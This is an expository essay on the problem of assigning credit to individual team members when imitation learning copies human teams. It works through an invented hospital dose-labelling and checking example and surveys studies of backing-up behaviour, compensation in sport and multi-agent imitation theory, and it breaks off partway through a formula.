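# Attributing good outcomes to individuals when imitating human teams

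## One result, several people's choices

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acquires a skill by copying others who already have it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces it to work on robots and self-driving vehicles in the late 1980s and describes later applications to video games, medical treatment and text generation. In the simplest case, one system copies one expert. But people often work in teams, and then the record shows what each member did and how the team fared, but not whose choices made things go well. Working out how much each member, or each action, contributed to a shared result is called the credit assignment problem. A system that gets it wrong may copy a habit that only worked because a colleague kept correcting the mistakes it caused, or may avoid the corrections as if they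 were the fault.

### What the learner has to work with

A demonstration is a record of what people did in a task: the situations they met and the action they took in each. From demonstrations the learner builds a policy, a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get from one to the other. It treats imitation as prediction: given the situation $s$, guess the demonstrator's action $a$. For a policy $\pi$ that outputs probabilities, training searches for the $\pi$ that minimises

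$$-\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over all recorded pairs, which amounts to making the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for how things turned out, so a demonstrator's blunder counts as much as the same person's best move. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis state that the usual aim is to replicate the expert, not to outdo them, although some methods give less weight to actions that look like noise. A close fit also doesn't guarantee good results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, links success in use to whether the demonstrations cover the situations the learner meets when acting by itself.

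*Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) represents a team's record as a Markov game. At each time step the environment is in some state, every member takes an action, and the next state depends on all those actions. One episode produces a collective trajectory $\tau = (s_0, \mathbf{a}_0, \dots, s_T)$, where $\mathbf{a}_t$ lists every member's action at step $t$, and the whole trajectory gets a single score. The score might be the number of incidents in a stretch of traffic, or whether an online conversation went awry. The paper's plainest example is football, where the final score is easy to see but each player's contribution to it is hard to determine.

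Copying the entire team at once avoids having to divide credit among its members. *R2BC* (2025) observes that when all members' demonstrations are synchronised, imitating a team reduces to imitating a single agent whose "action" is the whole list of individual actions. But the copy includes the lapses along with whatever made up for them, and it is of little use to a designer who wants one machine to fill one place in a team of people. That designer needs a single member's policy. In the formal setting of *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), the joint policy is a product of the members' own policies, $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s) \cdots \pi_n(a_n \mid s)$, so one member's policy can be separated from the rest. The team's expected score is harder to divide among members because it depends on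 all their policies together.

The record also doesn't show what people were thinking. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) starts from the premise that nobody can know which subtask each member had in mind at the time, so the demonstrations contain only observations and actions. If one nurse repeats a check out of habit and another repeats it because something looked wrong, the recorded action is the same.

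### Why one score is not enough

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, study teams whose members act in a fixed order and share one reward, and call individual credit in such teams "under-determined". If a team of two scores 1, and the score is the sum of the members' contributions, $c_1 + c_2 = 1$, then an even split fits, but so does giving all the credit to either member, or setting $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = -2$. More episodes add more equations, but these help only if the members' choices vary separately, because no number of episodes can separate the contributions of two choices that always occur together. The example also assumes that contributions can be added, which is false whenever the worth of one person's action depends on what another has done.

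It helps to know each participant's identity, since the same person may appear in several teams. Franzmeyer and colleagues call the problem degenerate when records give every participant a new identifier each time, because the members of a group then can't be told apart by scores alone.

Many training methods for artificial teams give every agent the team's shared score without working out who contributed what. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that this updates all agents as if they had contributed equally, even when one role does most of the work. Contributions can be extremely unequal. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), one message from a critic explaining why a plan will fail can turn a 1,500-step run by a team of language models from failure into success.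 Both papers concern software agents, so their figures don't measure how unevenly people contribute, but the algebra is the same for people.

### Norms, and covering for a lapse

In a hospital team of two, one person prepares a dose of medicine and should label the syringe, and the other checks the dose before a patient receives it. Two kinds of choice can lead to a correct dose. Labelling is a norm-carrying choice, meaning that it follows the standard designers want a learner to acquire and helps even when no teammate has fallen short. If the preparer leaves the label off and the checker goes back over the drug, strength and amount, the extra check is a compensating choice, which helps because a teammate has fallen short or has too much to do. Team researchers have studied this kind of help for decades as "backing-up behaviour".

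A good team may well hold its members to the rule "help when a partner lapses", so the compensating choice can itself follow a norm. Philosophers call duties of roughly this kind contrary-to-duty obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines one as an obligation whose condition holds only if someone has violated a primary obligation. For example, if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise. The definition fits the checker's duty because it does not require the same person to break the first duty and carry the second.

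Duties that arise when another duty is breached have given logicians trouble since Roderick Chisholm wrote about them in 1963. In ordinary language, these four statements are consistent: you ought to keep a promise, if you keep it you ought not to apologise, if you break it you ought to apologise, and you do break it. Translated in the obvious way into standard deontic logic (the usual formal logic of "ought"), they imply both a duty to apologise and a duty not to. Most of the proposed repairs distinguish "ought, given the breach" from "ought". A learner needs to make the same distinction. If it learns "re-check" without "when the label is missing", it has learned a different norm, quite possibly one that nobody on the team was following.

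Some formal work on learning norms includes the condition in the norm itself. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) defines a conditional norm as a triple $(\phi_C, Z(\phi_Z), \phi_D)$: a condition that switches the norm on, an obligation or prohibition, and a deadline. In this form, the checker's norm would be that once a dose arrives without a label, a full re-check is obligatory before anyone gives the dose. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a less expressive method, in which an agent infers norms by watching others travel through a simulated road network. The method produced many false obligations when the agent had observed only a few journeys. Its structure of norms also leaves out contrary-to-duty obligations, so a learner built that way could not represent the checker's rule, however long it watched.

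### Cause, desert and imitation

Someone who asks "Who made this go well?" may want to know what caused the result, who deserves praise, or which behaviour a learner should copy, and these questions often have different answers.

When teammates cover for each other, one person's action can cause a result that would have happened without it. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses the stock example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if she had not thrown. Under the paper's definition, roughly, an event is a cause if the result depends on it under some contingency, such as Billy's not throwing. Further conditions rule out Billy's own throw as a cause. A cause's degree of responsibility is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of changes needed to make the result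 depend on it. Suzy gets 1/2 because only Billy's throw has to change. A voter in an 11–0 election gets 1/6 because five other votes must flip before that voter's matters. A preparer who labels a dose is in Suzy's position if a colleague reliably re-checks unlabelled doses, because the dose would probably have come out right without the label. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) applies the same definitions to failed plans that a group carried out together.

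Chockler and Halpern define blame so that it also depends on what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the ten knows which. The man with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that even this falls short of moral judgement, because their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

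*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) gives a clear case of someone deserving blame despite a good result. Two children are drowning, and two swimmers could easily save one each. One swimmer sees that the other can just manage both, and does nothing. The other swimmer saves both children. The result could not be better, but Finley holds that the idle swimmer has wronged both a child and the other rescuer. Philosophers disagree about whether the other rescuer was obliged to do the extra work. Peter Singer holds that we must do more when others do less, while L. J. Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller object that this is unfair to the conscientious. Finley argues that the conscientious must take up at least some of the slack, and that the person who left it is responsible for the unfairness. If he is right, a checker can have a duty to cover for a preparer who remains fully answerable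 for the missing label.

Deciding what to copy requires predicting what an action would do in the situations the learner will meet, alongside the teammates it will have. Judging the people in the record fairly does not settle that, and researchers who work on one problem sometimes say they are not addressing the other. Triantafyllou and colleagues state that they want to evaluate agents' contributions to a system's inefficiency, ideally in a fair and interpretable way, and that helping agents learn is not their focus. Franzmeyer and colleagues want to know whom to imitate and do not assign blame.

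A definition made for one purpose can give the wrong result when used for another. *CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving by software agents, credits an agent with a "contribution" when its action helps a teammate to act well, and separately tracks its "responsibility" for risk that a safer action would have avoided. Read literally, the definition of contribution might reward a preparer who leaves off a label, if the omission prompts a colleague to do an excellent re-check, and the lapse would count only under responsibility.

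### The dose, the label and the check

The two roles in the hospital example are based on real practice. The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025), a US accreditation standard in force for office-based surgery since January 2026, requires staff to label each medicine as soon as they have prepared it, unless they give it at once. If the person who prepares a medicine is not the one who will give it, two qualified people must verify the label, aloud and by eye.

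In the example, the preparer labels the dose (L) or skips the label (S), half the time each. The checker sees which. After L the checker always does a quick check (Q), and after S always a full re-check (R). The chance that the patient gets a correct dose depends on both choices:

| Preparer | Checker | Chance of a correct dose | Share of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (L) | Quick check (Q) | 0.95 | one half |
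| Labels (L) | Full re-check (R) | 0.97 | none |
| Skips (S) | Full re-check (R) | 0.90 | one half |
| Skips (S) | Quick check (Q) | 0.50 | none |

These numbers are invented and are not estimates for real hospitals. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that nurses carry out mandatory double checks in roughly 50% to almost 100% of cases, and that there is still too little evidence to say whether a second check reduces medication errors.

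Suppose an analyst has the records of 1,000 doses but no table. About 500 doses have a label, and about 475 of those are correct. Of the 500 without a label, about 450 are correct. Labelling seems to raise the chance of a correct dose by only 0.05. Full re-checks seem to do harm, because doses that got one were correct 90% of the time, against 95% for doses that got the quick check.

Both readings are badly off, and the table shows why. After a skipped label, a full re-check raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40, or about 200 of those 500 doses. Even after a label it adds 0.02. So re-checking is better than quick checking in either situation and looks worse overall, simply because the checker does it when things have already gone wrong. Labelling looks nearly worthless for a related reason: the checker's extra work fills most of the hole that a missing label leaves.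 (The score also leaves out the checker's time. Otherwise the table would recommend a full re-check for every dose, and the condition "when the label is missing" would lose its point.)

Medical statisticians call the checker's half of this problem confounding by indication. Doctors give a treatment to the patients who need it most, and those patients die more often, so the treatment looks dangerous. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated a treatment that cut the odds of dying by 40%, a true odds ratio of 0.6. When the sickest patients were about twice as likely as the healthiest to receive it, an unadjusted comparison gave an odds ratio of 1.0, or no effect. When they were more than five times as likely, the ratio was 1.6, an apparent harm. With poor adjustment for how ill the patients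 were, enlarging the simulated studies from 1,000 patients to 10,000 made false findings of harm more common.

The remedy in medicine is to compare patients who were equally ill, and when illness was measured accurately, the simulated studies generally recovered the true effect. The equivalent for the doses would be to compare re-checks with quick checks among unlabelled doses only. The records don't allow this because this checker never did a quick check on an unlabelled dose. The 0.50 on which the re-check's whole value depends is therefore not in the data, and even a million more doses from the same pair would not supply it. It has to come from a checker with different habits, an experiment, a simulator, or an assumption about how medicines go wrong.

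## How people cover for each other in teams

Researchers who study help in teams usually give one member of a small team too much to do and count how often the others step in. They therefore know who needed help and why, which we can't tell from the hospital records. Most of their participants, though, have been business students playing a military computer game, and they needed help because they had too much work, not because someone had skipped a duty. Any conclusion we draw from these experiments about missing labels is an inference.

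### Whose need counts

In 2003 Christopher Porter and colleagues defined backing-up behaviour as effort or resources that people choose to give a teammate to help them meet the goals of their role. According to *When Does Teamwork Translate Into Improved Team Performance?* (Porter, Gogus and Yu, 2010), the 2003 study counted a need for help as legitimate if the situation objectively called for help and the person who needed it could not control the cause. Teams in that study gave more help when one member had more work than their resources could cover, and teams with an overloaded member scored better the more they helped.

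In the syringe example, whether the preparer has a legitimate need depends on what was within the preparer's control. A preparer called away to an emergency before labeling the syringe has a legitimate need, but one who can't be bothered to label it does not, even though the patient needs the re-check just as much. Both re-checks are compensating choices, but the experiments only created needs like the interrupted preparer's. A team might also want its members to treat the two preparers differently, for instance by covering for the first and complaining about the second, and a learner that didn't distinguish between them would miss this.

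Advice to teams tends to present covering for teammates as simply good. *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration*, for example, describes well-functioning science teams as ones whose members step in even when the work isn't their responsibility.

### What helping cost the helpers

In *Harmful Help*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) objected that earlier researchers had studied how help affected its recipient and ignored the helper's own job. They put 272 students into 68 teams of four. Each member guarded one quadrant of a restricted airspace for 30 minutes and had to disable enemy targets while leaving friendly ones alone. A team started with 50,000 points and lost one or two points for every second an enemy spent in the airspace.

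Every team faced 144 targets. In "even" teams, each member got 36. In "uneven" teams, one member got 72 and the other three got 24 each. Help was measured by the number of times the other three cleared an enemy from the fourth member's quadrant, and neglect by the number of enemies they failed to disable in their own quadrants.

The overall correlations make help look terrible. Teams that helped more had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.59. But uneven teams received far more help than even ones (a correlation of 0.81 between help and the uneven condition) and also did far worse (−0.71). The standard formula for a partial correlation removes the part that the workload condition accounts for:

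$$\frac{-0.59-(-0.71)(0.81)}{\sqrt{(1-0.71^2)(1-0.81^2)}}\approx -0.04$$

The remaining figure is close to zero. Barnes and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from their rounded correlations. It shows the checker's problem again in data from real people, who help where things are already going badly. A figure near zero doesn't prove that the help was useless, since teams in the same condition may still have differed in how badly they needed it.

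Among teams in the same workload condition, a rise of one standard deviation in neglected work was associated with a score about half a standard deviation lower (a standardised coefficient of −0.51). More work completed by the person receiving help was associated with a higher score (a coefficient of 0.34).

The evidence that helping *causes* neglect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Across all 68 teams, those that helped more left less of the helpers' own work undone (−0.27). Barnes and colleagues had predicted the opposite, although they count this result as support. The design probably explains the negative sign. The three helpers in an uneven team had 72 targets of their own between them, against 108 in an even team, so they had less to neglect. The predicted link appears only in a model that lets the two conditions differ, with a slope of 2.04 in even teams and about 0.5 in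 uneven teams, where it is not distinguishable from zero.

The published means and correlations imply roughly two acts of help per game in even teams and 21 in uneven ones, so the steep slope in even teams rests on small differences among teams whose members rarely helped each other. It's plausible that people with a full load drop some of their own work when they help. The experiment found no clear sign that helpers with time to spare did the same.

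### Help now, less work later

The same teams then had ten minutes to plan and played for another half hour. People who had received more help from teammates in the first game disabled fewer enemies in the second (a standardised coefficient of −0.25), after adjustment for their first-game total and the second game's workload condition. Barnes and colleagues had also varied whether one particular teammate could see the recipient's targets without sending a vehicle to look, and the drop appeared only in teams where that teammate could.

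Their explanation is that people come to rely on help, especially when someone can confirm that they need it. However, they did not measure motivation, and two other explanations fit. Teams used to helping may have kept helping in the second game, which would have left the recipient fewer targets to disable. The people who got the most help in the first game were also mostly those who had just struggled with 72 targets. The analysis does not control for help in the second game or for that earlier struggle.

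If the explanation is right and holds outside the laboratory, a preparer may skip labels partly because the checker always re-checks. Each re-check would then save one dose but make the next missing label more likely. Anyone who scored the doses one at a time would credit the checker for every dose saved and miss that the re-checks were contributing to the missing labels.

### When backing up pays

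Porter and colleagues separated need from workload in their 2010 experiment, which used the same game with 69 teams. Every team had 16 vehicles and one member who faced most of the enemies. In about half the teams, this busy member had the same mixed set of vehicles as everyone else and couldn't cope alone. In the rest, the busy member had all four of the team's tanks, its most powerful vehicles, and could cope alone. An observer who counted only the enemies would have seen the same overload in both groups.

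In the first of two half-hour games, among teams whose busy member couldn't cope, those with more help scored higher. Help made no difference to scores in the other teams, or in either group in the second game. The researchers suggest that players had become better at their own jobs, so help increasingly duplicated work the recipient could now do.

These results are fairly shaky. The interaction between help and need in the first game reached only p < .10, as did the three-way interaction testing whether that relationship changed over time. Among teams with a real need, however, a direct comparison found that help was worth less in the second game than in the first (p < .05).

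The teams didn't cut back on helping, though, averaging 13.9 acts of help in the first game and 14.7 in the second. If the pattern is real, a learner trained on the second game would copy a habit that was no longer useful. The helpers' actions wouldn't show this, because the change was in the skill of the people they were helping.

Monitoring teammates was more consistently associated with good results. Porter and colleagues asked players how closely they had followed their teammates' actions. In teams with a real need, more monitoring was associated with higher scores in both games. Monitoring takes attention but no vehicles, which may be why it stayed worthwhile. It is also much harder to copy from a record of actions, because the record doesn't show when a player watches a colleague and rightly decides to do nothing.

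### Compensation as movement scientists measure it

Movement scientists study adjustments between teammates that are often too quick and too small to count as separate acts of help, and call the pattern reciprocal compensation. *Team Synergies in Sport* (Araújo and Davids, 2016) defines it this way: when one player contributes more or less than expected, others adjust so that the team still reaches its goal. *A Multi-Level Interdependent Hierarchy of Interpersonal Synergies in Team Sports* (Santos and Passos, 2021) gives a football example in which a full back fails to stop an opposing winger and a centre back comes across to stop him.

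The usual way to measure this is the uncontrolled manifold method. Suppose two people, A and B, press on the same plate, and their forces must sum to 10. They make four attempts:

| Attempt | Force from A | Force from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Each person averages 5, and their forces vary equally. In attempts 1 and 2 their departures from 5 cancel out, and in attempts 3 and 4 they add up. On a graph of A's force against B's, all the pairs that sum to 10 lie on a straight line. This line is called the uncontrolled manifold because the partners don't need to control where on it they are, as long as they stay on it.

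The method splits the variation into a part along the line, which leaves the total alone, and a part at right angles to it, which disturbs the total. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two departures from average on a given attempt, then

$$V_{UCM} = \text{mean of } \frac{(d_A - d_B)^2}{2}, \qquad V_{ORT} = \text{mean of } \frac{(d_A + d_B)^2}{2}$$

In attempt 1, the departures are −2 and 2, which adds $(-4)^2/2 = 8$ to the harmless part and nothing to the harmful part. Attempt 2 adds the same amounts. Attempts 3 and 4 each add 2 to the harmful part. Over the four attempts, the harmless part averages $V_{UCM} = 4$ and the harmful part averages $V_{ORT} = 1$, a ratio of 4. Researchers take a ratio above 1 as a sign that the partners are compensating for each other.

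Multiplying out the squares shows that the two parts differ only in the sign of the covariance between the partners' forces, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when one person tends to press harder as the other presses more lightly. But covariance is symmetric, so swapping the labels A and B leaves every number the same. In attempt 1, A may have fallen short and B covered, or B may have pressed too hard and A eased off to correct the total. They might also have agreed beforehand to take turns pressing harder. The method can detect that compensation probably happened, but it can't identify who compensated, which an imitator needs to know.

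A low ratio also doesn't mean bad teamwork, because a team may have little to cover for. Two steady people whose small errors are equal in size and unrelated will have a ratio of about 1 and a nearly perfect total.

Some movement scientists deliberately leave out the question of fault. Araújo and Davids, for example, avoid the term "error compensation", which other researchers use for the same property, because an observer who calls something an error is assuming a norm. That is reasonable for describing coordination, but someone who wants to teach a machine the norm has to get it from another source.

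*Inter-limb and inter-agent coordination in an original joint-action game* (Cheillan, Milho and Passos, 2025) applied the method to pairs of students. The partners stood face to face on wobbly half-spheres, holding a large board between them. They steered a ball around a circular track on the board for 60 seconds at a time, without discussing strategy. The shared result was the height of the board's centre, and the individual contributions were the heights of each partner's hands. Twelve pairs did 30 trials each, and 11 pairs provided usable hand data.

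The ratio rose between the first 15 trials and the last 15, but its average stayed below 1 even after practice, so the typical trial did not show compensation as the method defines it. When Cheillan and colleagues divided the trials by score, the average ratio was above 1 in the high-scoring trials and significantly lower in the low-scoring ones. The correlation between ratio and score was 0.40, so one accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other.

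Better compensation may have produced better scores, or a smoothly rolling ball may have made it easier for the partners to balance each other's movements. The partners also held a single rigid board, so each could feel what the other was doing, which a preparer and a checker can't. The ratio is based on 1,680 measurements across a whole minute of play, so it can't be used to identify any one movement as a rescue.

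### Covering so that nobody notices

For *Coping in Teams* (2018), Leprince, D'Arripe-Longueville and Doron interviewed ten French athletes from five team sports about how their teams deal with stress during matches. Six described compensation, the researchers' term for adapting the team's play to relieve a struggling teammate and make up for their weaknesses. One volleyball player said the team would make up for a player's poor passing until he got back into the game. In basketball, when the point guard had difficulty, the other players spread the marking among themselves. When teammates divide the extra work like this, each one's contribution may be too small to identify.

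Among the athletes whom Leprince and colleagues quote, only a 38-year-old volleyball captain describes covering meant to hide a lapse. She said some of her teammates try to make up for her so that nobody can see she isn't really in the game, but that it shows "if you know where to look" because they don't compensate very well. We can't tell from the interviews how common this is. But the covering that shows up in a record may be mostly the clumsy kind, in which case a learner would see the fewest signs of compensation where people are best at it.

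Players' own accounts after a game can be misleading. One rugby player told interviewers that he tends to take the blame for certain mistakes so that the others aren't affected by them. That may be good for the team, but an analyst who used his account to assign credit would assign it wrongly.

### In people's heads or between them

According to one long-standing view, teams coordinate well because their members have similar mental models, meaning internal pictures of the task and of who does what. These shared pictures help a teammate know when to step in. For example, a checker who shares the preparer's picture of the job knows what a missing label means without being told.

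Nancy Cooke and colleagues argue in their theory of interactive team cognition that a team's thinking is an activity, made up of what members do with one another, such as asking, telling and correcting. They say researchers should measure it in the team as a whole, because adding up what each member knows would miss it.

Araújo and Davids also reject the shared-knowledge account, but for different reasons. They argue that keeping track of who knows what at every moment of a match would take an enormous amount of mental computation, and that researchers have found it hard to verify how one player's mental model changes when another's does. They also object that the evidence comes largely from what players say afterwards. They propose instead that teammates learn through practice to perceive the same opportunities for action, and respond to those directly.

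Their doubt about how a mental representation could exist outside any one person's mind seems the weakest of these objections, because "shared" need only mean "similar". Two nurses can each know the labelling rule without a collective mind to store it. The objection about speed is stronger, at least in sport, where players adjust to each other in fractions of a second, but it has much less force in a hospital, where the checker has time to think.

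Who should get credit for a good re-check depends on where the knowledge behind it lies. If it is in the checker's head, it makes sense to credit the checker and to try to extract the rule behind the re-check. The checker would probably also take most of that skill to another team, though perhaps not all of it, since some of the knowledge may fit only the old colleagues. If the knowledge lies in the interaction, some of the credit belongs to an exchange between colleagues and can't be divided cleanly. For example, the checker may have looked again because the preparer hesitated while handing over the syringe. A machine that copied only the checker would then depend on a hesitation that its new colleagues never show.

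Individual credit still makes sense under both views. Even if thinking happens between people, we can ask how the team would do with a different checker. But Cooke's view implies that the answer depends on the team the person is in, and that a record without the conversation may leave out the part that mattered.

### Signs that an act was compensation

A learner has to infer covering from what an observer could see. Team research suggests four signs: a teammate visibly needed help, the helper acted outside their own role, the help came just after something went wrong, and the helper left other work undone. Nobody appears to have tested these signs on cases where the right answer was known, so how far to trust each one is a judgement based on the studies above.

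Visible need is the most natural sign, but a poor one by itself. The published means and correlations from Porter and colleagues' 2010 experiment imply that teams whose busy member could cope alone still had about 11 acts of help in the first game, compared with about 16 in teams whose busy member could not. An observer who labelled all of those acts as necessary rescues would have been wrong very often. Need is a better sign when the record includes both how much a person had to do and what they had to work with. People also help because someone asks, or to be nice. And some needs never become visible, like those of the volleyball captain on the days when her teammates covered well.

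The experimenters measure help by acts outside a player's role, counting the enemies each player clears from somebody else's quadrant. This works when roles have sharp borders. Porter, Gogus and Yu (2011), in *Does Backing Up Behavior Explain the Efficacy–Performance Relationship in Teams?*, used such a count with 104 teams in which each member had a different type of vehicle, so clearing a target from a colleague's quadrant could be a rescue or ordinary specialist work. They limited the problem by counting only targets from deliberate surges that exceeded one member's capacity. They also describe a player who can't help directly but notices that a colleague is swamped and tells two others where to go. Those two would get credit under this count, but the player who organised the rescue would not.

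Outside the laboratory, helping is often part of the job. *Go to work or report sick?*, a focus-group study of catering staff on offshore installations, describes crews in which each member cleans an assigned area and is then expected to help whoever hasn't finished. When a colleague had a bad back, the others did the heavy work and gave them lighter tasks. A record of who cleaned what would look like a normal division of labour. *Analysis of Communication, Team Situational Awareness, and Feedback* reports the opposite mistake, in a computer tutor for teams that counted backing-up as an error because attributing it correctly was too complex. This sign doesn't work at all for the syringe, because the full re-check is the checker's own job.

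Timing is more informative there. The re-check comes after the missing label and never without it, which is strong evidence of a response. Timing can also help with the two people pressing on a plate, because whoever changed force second is more likely to have been compensating. Araújo and Davids describe one measure of such delays, the "readjustment delay", which is the time a footballer takes to adapt position to a teammate's movement. It shortened over a 15-week training programme.

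That result also shows how the sign weakens as teams improve. The gap between lapse and response shrinks as teammates get to know each other better, and a very good partner may move before the lapse happens. Two players can also react to the same event, such as a bounce of the ball, at slightly different times without either covering for anyone.

Work left undone is the least useful of the four signs. In Barnes and colleagues' first game, nearly all the help came from people with light workloads, and among them helping had no detectable link with neglecting their own work. Undone work may identify helpers who were already fully occupied, but people also leave work undone because they are slow, tired or idle. A learner that took it as proof of generosity would sometimes credit people just for neglecting their work.

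## What copying does when no credit is assigned

Behaviour cloning does not use these signs. The harm this does depends on how much of the team the designer copies and on who works beside the copy.

### A whole team or a single seat

Suppose a designer clones both members of the hospital pair and sets the clones to work together. With enough records, the cloned preparer labels half the doses and the cloned checker fully re-checks the other half, so they succeed as often as the people did:

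$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.925$$

Cloning team members separately does not in itself hurt performance. The experiments in *R2BC* include four simulated tasks for teams of two or three robots. Giving each robot its own network, trained on recordings of the whole team, worked about as well as using one network for the whole team on two tasks and significantly better on the other two.

Trouble starts when a clone gets a new partner or misses something the person could see:

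| Clone | Works beside | Chance of a correct dose |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | The recorded checker | 92.5% |
| Preparer | A checker who always does a quick check | 72.5% |
| Checker that sees the label | The recorded preparer | 92.5% |
| Checker that sees the label | A preparer who never labels | 90% |
| Checker that can't see the label | The recorded preparer | 83% |
| Checker that can't see the label | A preparer who never labels | 70% |

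When paired with a checker who always does a quick check, the preparer's clone fails 27.5% of the time, up from 7.5%. The clone has copied the preparer correctly, since the person would have done just as badly with this checker. The records never showed how often skipped labels would lead to failure if the checker didn't compensate for them.

The checker's clone fails for a different reason. If the camera angle hides the label, the clone learns only that the checker re-checks half the time, so it re-checks at random. All four combinations of label and check then become equally common, and the average of 0.95, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.50 is 0.83. A clone that sees the label learns the checker's rule for when to re-check, so it works even with a preparer who never labels anything.

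A designer can't tell from a training loss of 0.69 per dose whether the person was inconsistent or the camera didn't record the cue. The preparer's clone can do no better than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the preparer's choices look like coin tosses. The checker's clone also gets 0.69 if its input omits the label, but close to 0 if the label is included.

People also depend on their partners in ways that are harder to spot than a missing label. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from each other. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, calculated how often each play should fail if players took hints only at face value. Across 425 human games, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than calculated. They attribute the difference mainly to conventions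 that give hints extra meaning, although partners who simply choose helpful cards to hint at would also reduce failures. These players belong to an online community that teaches its conventions, so the difference may be smaller for people in general. A clone of one of these players would lose some of this advantage with a partner who used other conventions. Fukushima and Puphal also point out that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed but doesn't identify it.

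### Keeping only the successes

Throwing away the failures and cloning what remains improves the clone only slightly. Of the 1,000 hospital doses, about 925 are correct, and 475 of those have labels, so filtering raises the share of labelled doses from 50% to 51.4%. When paired with a checker who always does a quick check, the preparer's clone succeeds 73.1% of the time instead of 72.5%.

For the checker that can't see labels, filtering slightly lowers the success rate, from 83.0% to 82.7%. Re-checks make up only 48.6% of the successful records, so the new clone re-checks a little less often.

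The filter multiplies the odds of labelling by the ratio of the success rate with labelling to the success rate without it. With the recorded checker, this ratio is $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$. If the same preparer had worked with someone who always did a quick check, the ratio would have been $0.95/0.50 = 1.9$, and one round of filtering would have raised labelling from 50% to 65.5%. A learner therefore gains less from filtering by results when the checker covers better for the preparer.

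Repeating the process helps, but slowly. Suppose the designer trains a preparer on the successes, lets it work with the same checker, filters again, and so on. The preparer would label 90% of doses after 41 rounds with the recorded checker, or after 4 with the checker who always does a quick check.

### Value and regret

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, drew a more general distinction between matching a team's results and matching its responses. They imagine an app that learns to give directions to a group of drivers by copying an expert. If $J_i$ is how well driver $i$ does on average, the value gap is the largest shortfall any driver suffers under the copy when everyone obeys:

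$$\max_i \big( J_i(\text{expert}) - J_i(\text{copy}) \big)$$

If a clone of the whole group has average error $\epsilon$ and a journey has $H$ steps, this gap is at most of order $\epsilon H^2$. The square appears because an error can happen at any of the $H$ steps and can spoil all the steps that follow.

Drivers don't have to obey, however. Regret is the most that any one driver could gain by ignoring the directions while the others follow them, and the regret gap is the copy's regret minus the expert's. For a particular departure by driver $i$, the difference between the gain under the copy and the gain under the expert is

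$$\big[J_i(\text{copy, departure}) - J_i(\text{expert, departure})\big] + \big[J_i(\text{expert}) - J_i(\text{copy})\big]$$

Good cloning makes the second bracket small. The first bracket depends on what the expert would have done after the departure, which the records don't show if nobody in them departed. Tang and colleagues prove that a copy can match the expert's actions exactly in every situation the expert meets and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the task. In their example, the expert keeps everyone on one path. If a single agent leaves that path, the group reaches a state absent from the data, where the copy may recommend anything.

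A variation on the hospital example shows how this could damage a norm. In it, a stricter checker sends back every unlabelled dose. The preparer would like to skip labels, because that normally saves effort worth 0.10 on the same scale as the chance of a correct dose. With this checker, skipping saves nothing, so the preparer labels everything and 95% of doses are correct. A clone of the checker matches these records perfectly, but the records contain no unlabelled doses.

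If the clone happens to respond to a missing label with a full re-check, the preparer gets $0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00$ by skipping the label and only 0.95 by adding it. The preparer then stops labelling, and the team's success rate falls to 90%. If the clone does a quick check instead, the preparer gets only 0.60 by skipping the label, so has no reason to skip it. But if the preparer forgets the label by accident, the patient has only a 50% chance of a correct dose, whereas the strict checker would have caught the mistake.

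Tang and colleagues accept that the value gap can be a reasonable target when members aren't pursuing their own interests, and many human teams are closer to that case than drivers sharing a road are. But a tired or newly hired colleague departs from the recorded routine just as a selfish one does, and the clone lacks the same information in both cases, even if nobody is exploiting the gap.

### How much the records must cover

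How much data would be enough? Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, answer this for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. With $N$ recorded games, the most that players could gain by departing from the clones' strategies is at most

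$$C \times \frac{\text{a constant for the game}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

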